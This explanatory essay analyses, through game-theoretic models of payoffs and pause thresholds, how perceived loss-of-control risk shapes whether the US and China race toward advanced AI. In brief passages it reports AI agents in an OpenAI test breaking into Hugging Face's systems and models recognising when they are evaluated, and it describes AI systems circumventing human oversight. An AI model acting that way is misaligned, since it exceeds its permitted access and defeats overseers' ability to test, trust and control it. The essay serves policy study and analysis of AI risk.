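# How perceived danger shapes whether states race to build advanced AI

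## What it means for a state to act on perceived risk

An AI race is a competition between states to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, which lead in the technology and both have nuclear weapons. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI first. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both statements and respond that the winner could lose control of what it has built, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. A government deciding how fast to go has to weigh that danger against the benefits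 of winning without being able to measure either.

### Racing, and what the race is for

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival, sacrificing some safety to do so. A state can compete hard in AI, selling chips and chatbots around the world, without racing in this sense. Racing makes AI less safe because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, developing a very capable system without regard for safety is quicker and easier than developing a safe one. The alternative is to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets each state either carry on with standard precautions or halt for a time to make the technology as safe as possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms, each of which chooses a speed at every moment between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). Actual policy mostly falls between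 these extremes, but the two-way choice is easier to reason about.

States could be racing to build either of two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use much the same definitions and warn that others in use are not equivalent, which is one reason why a few people maintain that AGI has already arrived while others expect it to take decades. People also disagree about how soon ASI would follow AGI. If AI systems can do AI research, they can help to build better AI researchers, which can then do the same. People who expect this loop to run fast call it an intelligence explosion, and they think that whoever reaches AGI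 first might have ASI soon after. Others expect slow progress that leaves societies time to adapt.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science backed by 29 national governments, defines it in nearly the same way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes two routes to this outcome. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions over to AI systems because they trust the results or because their competitors are doing the same. The argument about racing is mostly about the active kind.

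Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" in research papers, laws and official reports and found no common one. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which, read literally, happens every day. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control, which have never occurred. Two officials who agree on all the facts could therefore give different estimates of the likelihood of "loss of control", one close to certainty and the other close to zero. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably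 achieve them, and by that definition people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. The Singapore Consensus's stricter meaning is the relevant one for a decision about racing, since only an outcome that people cannot reverse could plausibly outweigh winning.

### A danger nobody can measure

The simplest way to measure a risk is to multiply how likely the harm is by how severe it would be. A one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 100,000 both give an expected 100 deaths. Few people would treat these two risks alike, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether to focus on the small probability of harm or the large loss it would cause.

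The objective risk is the actual likelihood and severity of the harm. Insurers can estimate it closely for air travel because they have decades of flights and crashes to count. Loss of control has no such record, and the systems that could cause it did not yet exist in February, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions, all required: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Little more can be said than the report's conclusion that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

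Testing reduces the uncertainty less than one might hope. Casper and Mindermann note that laboratory results translate poorly to real-world settings, and that some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. Incidents give some evidence of how AI systems tend to behave, but not of how likely a catastrophe is. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that break-in as evidence that AI systems will violate rules meant to constrain them.

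Stix and colleagues decline to put a number on the likelihood. Roussel and colleagues need one for their model, and they take it from surveys of what AI researchers believe. Relying on belief is hard to avoid, because a government has only perceived risk to go on, meaning what a decision-maker believes about how likely and how bad the harm is. The word "perceived" does not imply that the belief is exaggerated or otherwise wrong. It may be exactly right, but nobody is in a position to check.

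Two neighbours might face a similar decision about a tree. A tree surgeon writes to tell them that the old beech on their boundary has some rot and could come down in a storm, but he can't say when. One wants it felled that week because her daughter's bedroom is under the heaviest branch. The other takes "could" to mean "probably won't", likes the shade, and would rather wait. They have the same evidence and neither is being foolish, but they disagree about things the letter can't settle: how likely the tree is to fall, what they could lose if it does, and what it is worth to them standing.

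### Four beliefs behind the decision

A government's choice is more complicated than the neighbours', because it has a rival. At least four beliefs bear on it.

One part of acting on perceived risk is the state's belief about the danger, which need not be carefully considered. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. If they do, they will make decisions as if the danger were close to zero.

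A state's decision to race also depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to come first than second. Some writers believe that the first state to get ASI could dominate the world, perhaps by finding its rival's submarines and mobile missiles or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if an ASI devised them. Others think any lead would be short because spies would steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, connect the winner's advantage to the first belief, noting that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its leading AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the event most likely to give one state a huge lead, but also the one in which people are most likely to lose control.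 Someone who believes in the explosion should therefore raise their estimates of both the danger and the prize, though in practice it is easy to raise only one.

A rival's progress in AI is harder to measure than its stock of planes and missiles, which analysts can count. Existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties will reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The belief that a rival is ahead can strongly influence what a state does, even if it is wrong. During the Cold War, the supposed "bomber gap" and "missile gap" helped to drive heavy spending on arms.

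The last belief is about whether the rival fears the technology, thinks it is in a race, and expects the other side to hold back. American officials commonly assume that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of this, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Public behaviour is weak evidence here, because a state racing in secret would look much the same. Rendall and colleagues also point out that, whatever China is doing now, its leaders may feel compelled to race if they come to believe that Washington is racing, which would make the American belief true.

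### When a choice is stable

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show how these beliefs fit together. Its central idea is the stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues explain it with an example like this: you and a friend are choosing between two coffee shops. Each of you has a favourite, but you would both rather be together than alone at your favourite. In the table, your score comes first and your friend's second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

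| | Friend goes to your favourite | Friend goes to their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to your favourite** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You go to your friend's favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two outcomes in which you meet are stable. If your friend is already at the shop you like less, you get 2 by joining them and 1 by staying away, so you go. The theory identifies the outcomes that would last once reached, but it does not predict which shop you will meet at.

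Two states now take the place of the friends, and they choose between pausing and racing instead of between shops. Each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If State B pauses, State A scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 2 each, when they could have scored 3 each by pausing. Talking does not help much, because each state has a reason to break its promise even if it expects the other to keep theirs. Only changing the scores would help, for example by penalizing cheating.

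| Coordination game | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a coordination game, pausing together and racing together are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. Some authors call this version a trust dilemma. A's best reply is to pause if it is confident that B will pause, but A will race if it suspects that B will, even though it would much prefer that both pause. Promises to pause therefore help in this game, provided the other side believes them.

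The two tables differ in one respect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather race alone than pause together, while in the coordination game it would rather pause together. A state that races alone will probably win, but if its leaders believe that a rushed ASI might escape their control, they also see a chance of ruin. Roussel and colleagues stress that this ruin would fall on both the developer and the rival. If the leaders believe the danger is great enough, they will prefer a joint pause to racing alone, even if nothing about the technology or the rival has changed.

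### Who decides, and whether belief decides anything

The tables treat a state as a single decision-maker, but real states are made up of groups that want different things. Here "the state" means the leaders who make the decision, the officials who brief them, the legislators who pass the laws and approve the funding, and the companies and voters who put pressure on all of them. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American president plays a game against the other party on a four-year cycle at the same time as a game against China, and that the domestic game may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies have particular influence because they build the systems and know the most about them, and they profit from policies that favour speed. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the race narrative to the technology industry, and compare it to earlier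 cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

The claim to be tested is that perceived danger drives whether states race. If the people who make up a state come to think loss of control is more likely or would be worse, and nothing else changes, the state should become more willing to slow down. Roussel and colleagues hold a version of this view and think perceptions are already moving in the right direction.

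The rival claim is that states pursue power and money whatever they believe about danger. Critics of a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) often argue along these lines. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered an October 2025 call for a ban by pointing to a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, announced by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They reason that if the other side is going ahead regardless, alarm at home is irrelevant.

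The rival claim has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, leaders see the danger clearly and judge that losing would be worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. But leaders who reason this way are still acting on perceived danger. They have weighed it against the advantage of winning and found it too small, and they could decide differently if they thought the danger was greater. In the stronger form, which is the real competitor, beliefs about danger have no effect on policy, because people in power adopt whichever beliefs suit the policy they already want. The lobbying gives this some support. It also makes the question hard to test, since belief and policy would then change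 together even though the belief had caused nothing.

The two could be told apart if an outside event, such as an accident, changed a state's beliefs and the state then made a decision that required it to give something up. Speeches and declarations are weak evidence because they require little sacrifice. Even decisions that do involve a sacrifice can be hard to interpret. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing. They may be right, but this does not show that fear of the technology held anyone back. Nvidia wanted the sales, and a government that cared mainly about money would have done the same.

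## How perceived danger tips the choice between racing and pausing

Researchers have used game theory to try to work out how much danger leaders would have to see before slowing down served their own interests. They assume that leaders weigh the danger of losing control against the advantage of winning. They put values on winning, losing and catastrophe, work out which choices are stable, and then change one value at a time to see when the stable choices change. The values are guesses, so the results don't forecast what Washington or Beijing will do. They are more useful for showing how much each belief affects the choice.

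### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

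If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team in the stable outcome chooses the same level:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a limit of 1

The maximum capability measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, to 1, where a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams can see each other's capability, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this information made the race more dangerous.

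The formula reflects how bad a disaster would be through enmity. Because a disaster always has a value of 0 and a win a value of 1, enmity equals the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose the two teams above come to believe that a disaster would be twice as bad as being beaten. Enmity drops from 1 to 0.5, the safety level rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero, even though the teams feel no friendlier toward each other. Armstrong and colleagues do not put it this way, but it follows from how they scale the payoffs.

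### When racing stops paying

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the cost of the danger explicit. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises on public policy. In their model two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. One of them is certain to develop AGI. Four quantities decide what they do:

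- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that gets it first.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, which can still adopt it later.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerated. It covers loss of control, and also misuse and conflict between great powers.
- *x* is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline pace comes first anyway when its rival accelerates. It is always below one half.

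Two countries going at the same pace each have a 50% chance of coming first. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 1 − *x*. Coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*, so accelerating alone brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). It also brings a perceived harm from loss of control, *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* exceeds the gain, a mutual slow pace is also stable, and they are in a coordination game. The value of *c* at which the game changes is the pause threshold, above which a state does better by pausing than by racing if its rival also pauses.

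As an invented example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from racing alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the threshold for *c* is 2. The table shows one country's expected payoff above and below that threshold.

| Perceived cost | Both slow | It races alone | It stays slow, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 1** | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| ***c* = 3** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When *c* is 1, the country gets 7 instead of 6 by racing against a slow rival, and 5 instead of 3 by racing against a fast one. When *c* is 3, it gets 5 instead of 6 by racing against a slow rival, so it would rather stay slow. The rows differ only in the belief about the cost. Since *c* is likelihood multiplied by severity, a change in either could have changed that belief.

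However, the last two columns show that if the rival races, the country does better by racing too, by 2 points in both rows. The difference would still be 2 points if *c* were 1,000, because the country bears *c* whether or not it joins the race. In this model, a higher perceived cost makes it possible for both countries to hold back, but it never gives either one a reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks, meaning that both countries know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. It also needs some way to check what the other country is doing.

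They assume that the two countries see the same risks and rewards, and that *c* is no higher when both accelerate than when only one does. They acknowledge that the second country might gain by copying the leader, which would weaken the case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* similarly challenges the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think.

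### Choosing again and again

Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. Until then, the countries benefit from weaker AI. Their choices therefore also depend on how large those benefits are and how close AGI appears to be.

In the case above, *c* is 1 and racing alone is worth 1 point more than staying slow. Suppose each country has to pick a pace and stick to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the slow pace needs to earn only about 0.11 points more per round than racing alone to remove the temptation to race. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn a full point more. A state that comes to believe AGI is near can therefore start racing without changing its mind about the danger. But it's doubtful that going slowly would earn more in the meantime,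 since a company that ships better models sooner will usually sell more of them. If racing alone earned 0.2 points more per round and the chance of AGI were 10%, *c* would have to exceed 3.8 instead of 2 for the slow pace to be stable.

Countries that can respond to each other can also each promise to stay slow for as long as the other does, and to race for good once it doesn't. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A country that cheats earns extra money for one round, after which both countries race and earn whatever racers earn. If two slow countries earn more than two racing ones, and AGI is far enough away, a cheater earns less overall than it would have by staying slow. The threat only works if each country can detect the other's racing. It also weakens as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to punish a cheater.

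### Putting ruin and defeat on one scale

Roussel and colleagues, in their preprint of May 2026, separate two things that RAND's *c* combines: how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. They also allow one state to be ahead. Their model has these parts:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the frontrunner over the laggard. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
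- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A *C* of 3 means that a catastrophe is worth −3.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead, or extra speed, improves the chance of winning. The higher it is, the more the outcome depends on luck.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

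Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, whichever of them caused it. If *r* is the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Racing lowers *s* and raises the chance of winning. The boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e to the power *B*. When σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so a state with an equal rival goes from a 50% chance of winning to 82%.

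Roussel and colleagues plot their results on charts. The figures for particular cases in the rest of this discussion come from putting numbers into their formulas and do not appear in the preprint. Suppose the rivals are equal and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has a 50% chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe. If it races instead, it has about an 82% chance of winning and an 85% chance that a win is safe, which gives a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore adds 19.5 percentage points to its chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold of about 1.59, and a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks *C* is higher than that.

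Pausing is a much worse trade-off for a state whose rival is racing. It lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, because the careless rival will probably win anyway. The state should pause only if *C* is above 8.86.

The general formulas, with *q* for the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, are

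pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^−*B*) × *q* − 1

pause even if the rival races: *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

Three values of *C* illustrate how the thresholds work. The payoffs are for one of two equal rivals, with *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1.

| Perceived cost | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
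| ***C* = 1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| ***C* = 3** | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| ***C* = 10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the first row Preemption, the second Trust and the third Safe Harmony. The first two match the two games in the RAND report. Safe Harmony has no counterpart there, because in RAND's model the shared harm is the same however many countries accelerate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while its rival races slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, because it might still win. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction makes pausing worthwhile. But the last two payoffs in the bottom row are almost equal, so the state has only a weak reason to pause.

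The model's fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. When the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice (Δ = 0.2), and *C* is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. At *C* = 3, equal rivals could settle on a joint pause, but these unequal rivals could not, even if they held the same view of the danger. The frontrunner can pause because it would still win 62% of the time, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, and all participants took account of what their opponent had just done. This gives the model some support, although laboratory participants have much less to lose than governments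 do.

### What moves the thresholds

A government's choice also depends on how bad it thinks losing the race would be. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. The formulas depend only on *W* divided by 1 + *C*, the ratio of the loss from defeat to the loss from catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity. Convincing a government that defeat is tolerable therefore has the same effect as convincing it that a catastrophe would be worse than it thought.

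Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has a larger effect. A state that races alone now wins 68% of the time instead of 82%, and the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. Leaders who put *C* at 3 would pause even if their rival raced. In practice, a higher σ means that speeding up does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI can be built at all, which isn't quite right because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so somebody always builds it. To represent the possibility that ASI can't be built, they would need to add an outcome in which nobody wins.

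A threshold of 1.59 is low. Pausing with a pausing rival makes sense for anyone who thinks that, compared with defeat, losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Most people who picture human extinction would put that ratio much higher. If governments followed this model and still preferred racing alone to a joint pause, the most likely reason would be that they thought catastrophe improbable.

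The formulas can test this with one adjustment. In the original model, a single number, *s*, sets both how risky racing is and how much faster it makes a state. If a leader reads a worrying report and raises her estimate of the risk from 15% to 30%, the model also doubles the speed gain, *B*, even though the report has not changed how fast her engineers work. Isolating the effect of belief requires holding *B* at 1.5 while the perceived chance of catastrophe changes. The table gives the thresholds for *C* with and without this adjustment, again for equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

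| Perceived chance that a racer who wins causes catastrophe | Speed gain fixed: pause if rival pauses | Speed gain fixed: pause even if rival races | Original formulas: pause if rival pauses | Original formulas: pause even if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 6.8 | 32 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| **15%** | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **30%** | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 21 |

With the speed gain fixed, a state's willingness to join a pause depends heavily on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. If it puts the chance at 5%, it must think catastrophe 6.8 times as bad as victory is good before it joins. At 30%, it would join even if it thought catastrophe only slightly worse than defeat. At 1%, which is not in the table, the threshold rises to about 38 times. Officials who regard the whole subject as science fiction put the chance lower still, and describing how terrible the outcome would be is unlikely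 to persuade them.

In the last column, doubling the perceived risk from 15% to 30% under the original formulas makes a state much less willing to pause against a racer, because the threshold jumps from 8.9 to 21. This makes sense if the rival has chosen to cut twice as many corners and is now twice as hard to catch, but not if both sides have only learned that the corners they were already cutting are more dangerous. The usual claim that greater perceived danger favours a pause holds in the second case, which the original model can't represent.

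### How far to trust the numbers

Roussel and colleagues used their judgement to choose 15% from within the range of estimates in surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad result was 31%. A different figure would have been as easy to defend, and the table shows how much depends on the choice.

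The surveys also measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, whereas the choice in the model depends on how much more likely racing makes one. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses and then wins runs no risk. If pausing still left a 5% risk, with the speed gain unchanged, the threshold for joining a pause would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7, and with a 10% risk it would be about 6. A leader who was deeply worried about ASI could still race if she doubted that a pause would make it any safer. The model also ends when the first state builds ASI. In reality, the losing state might go on to build a dangerous ASI of its own, which would weaken the case for winning carefully.

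The model's pause is also milder than the moratorium the preprint defends. When both states pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so one of them still gets ASI and all the power that comes with it. A ban that kept ASI from everyone would give neither state that power, which would change the calculation.

Roussel and colleagues treat the choice between pausing and racing as all or nothing. They admit that a middle course, in which a state continues but takes more care, might be best in some conditions, but defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide. It produces sharp thresholds, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model become gradually more careful. The basic result still holds when the choice is gradual. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance,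 and can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back together, in apparent conflict with the earlier finding that information is dangerous. A plausible explanation is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to keep, so they use what they know about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. States trying to keep a joint pause need to know whether the other side is cheating.

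Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, considers states that can sabotage a rival as well as race it. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in his starting model each does better by sabotaging the other. Weapons that upset the military balance, repeated play and the chance of a preemptive strike all make this worse. Abraham and colleagues found the opposite for repeated play, so whether states learn to cooperate over time depends on what else they can do to each other. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate. This cooperation supports nonproliferation, or keeping the technology from spreading, which need not involve either state slowing down.

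Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because perceived danger is rising, but they list as a limitation that they treat the cost of uncontrolled ASI as objective. If both states hold the same belief about that cost, *C* can be read as the perceived cost, and the arithmetic stays the same. If their beliefs differ, each state also has to guess what the other believes, and the preprint leaves that case to future work.

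### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however terrible, would not be enough to stop the race. In his model, two states are close to AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost and wins the prize if the AGI turns out to be safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both states suffer the same ruin.

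A state deploys when leading is better than following. The expected loss from ruin doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same for leader and follower. To illustrate Tan's formulas with invented numbers, suppose the investment costs 1, the chance of safe AI is 85% and the winner takes everything. A state will deploy to get ahead of its rival once the prize is worth more than 1/0.85, or about 1.2, however bad the ruin. But to break even on average, it needs a prize worth at least 2.9 if ruin means a loss of 10, and 18.8 if ruin means a loss of 100. Between 1.2 and the break-even value lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. This region widens as the loss from ruin grows.

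He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more terrible nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Refraining from deploying AGI still leaves a state exposed to its rival's AGI.

In Tan's model, as in RAND's table when the rival is already racing, the severity of ruin cancels out of a state's decision, but its likelihood does not cancel entirely. If the chance of safe AI falls from 85% to 50%, the prize has to be worth 2 instead of 1.2 before a state will deploy, because a state that wins with unsafe AI gets nothing. Perceived danger therefore still has a small effect. Sharing the prize would work much better. If the second state could count on half of it, neither would have a reason to go first, and each would deploy only when deploying was worthwhile in itself.

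Tan cites as support the acceleration of the race between the United States and China in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction. But the race would also have accelerated if leaders had heard the warnings and not believed them, so this evidence can't show that belief makes no difference.

Tan's result also depends on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy with the same risk. He acknowledges this when he compares his work with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose countries decide before the race has begun, while his take the rival's acceleration for granted. Frightening a government further will do little if it is sure its rival will never stop, as in Tan's model. But if it thinks its rival might stop too, and it fears the technology enough, it is in a coordination game.

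## When rivals judge the danger, or each other, differently

Two states are in a coordination game only if both would rather pause together than race alone. They may not agree on this, because their leaders read different reports, trust different advisers and rarely hear what the other side says in private. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, but their formulas also work if the states' figures differ. In the cases worked out here, the rivals are equal and the race is winner-takes-all. Each state will then pause alongside its rival if it puts *C* above 1.59, but will pause while its rival races only if it puts *C* above 8.86.

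### One worried state

Suppose State A puts *C* at 3 and State B puts it at 1. B races whatever A does. A would like a joint pause, but B won't join one, and a *C* of 3 is too low to make A pause alone. So both race, and an observer who saw only A's behaviour might conclude that its leaders weren't worried.

If A puts *C* at 10 instead, it pauses, and B races and wins about 82% of the time. A gives up most of its chance of winning in return for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. This is the right choice given how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be, but their opponents at home could easily attack it.

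Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a similar effect when states choose how careful to be instead of whether to pause. In their model, two states can differ in how bad they consider a disaster, on the assumption that democracies mind casualties more than autocracies do. The state that minds more is still less careful when its rival is careless than when its rival is careful.

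More rivals make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If five states could build ASI and each independently had an 80% chance of judging it too dangerous, the chance that all five would hold back would be 33%. They also cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

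Most of those projects were probably too small to matter. An unworried actor determines how fast others move only if it is close enough to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with *C* at 3, a clear frontrunner can pause while an unworried laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe stays below 6%. With the same fears, its leaders would have raced if the unworried rival had been level with them.

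### Fears the other side cannot see

Now suppose both states put *C* at 3. Each would prefer a joint pause, and the pause would be stable. But if each thinks the other puts *C* at 1, each expects the other to race, and races in response. Each is wrong about the other's fears, and neither is likely to find out, because each sees its rival doing what it expected.

| A's *C* | B's *C* | What each believes about the other | Stable outcome |
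|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The truth | Both race |
| 10 | 1 | The truth | A pauses, B races |
| 3 | 3 | The truth | Both pause, or both race |
| 3 | 3 | That the other puts *C* at 1 | Both race |

A state can do better by pausing even if it isn't certain that its rival will pause too. If it puts *C* at 3, pausing is the better choice as long as it sees at least a 48% chance that the rival will pause. That threshold rises to 79% if it puts *C* at 2 and falls to 20% if it puts *C* at 5. A state that perceives greater danger therefore wants the joint pause more and will accept a greater risk that its rival won't pause.

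A state may race even if it knows that its rival is worried. Suppose A is 90% sure that B also puts *C* at 3. A's diplomats then report that B's leaders think A is reckless and see only a 30% chance that it will pause. B needs that chance to be at least 48% before it will pause, so it will race. A can work this out, so it races too, despite being almost certain that B shares its fear. This is why Abraham and colleagues, in their RAND report, ask for common knowledge of the risks and not just knowledge. Separate secret briefings would alarm each government without changing what it expects the other to do. An assessment published jointly by both governments could change both their fears and their expectations of each other.

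### Knowing how capable the rival is

States also have to guess how far their rivals have got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that could see each other's capability took more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this is true only of some races. They keep most of the earlier model but add luck, so the best performer does not always win. The higher a number called decisiveness, the less luck matters. A state whose performance is better by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

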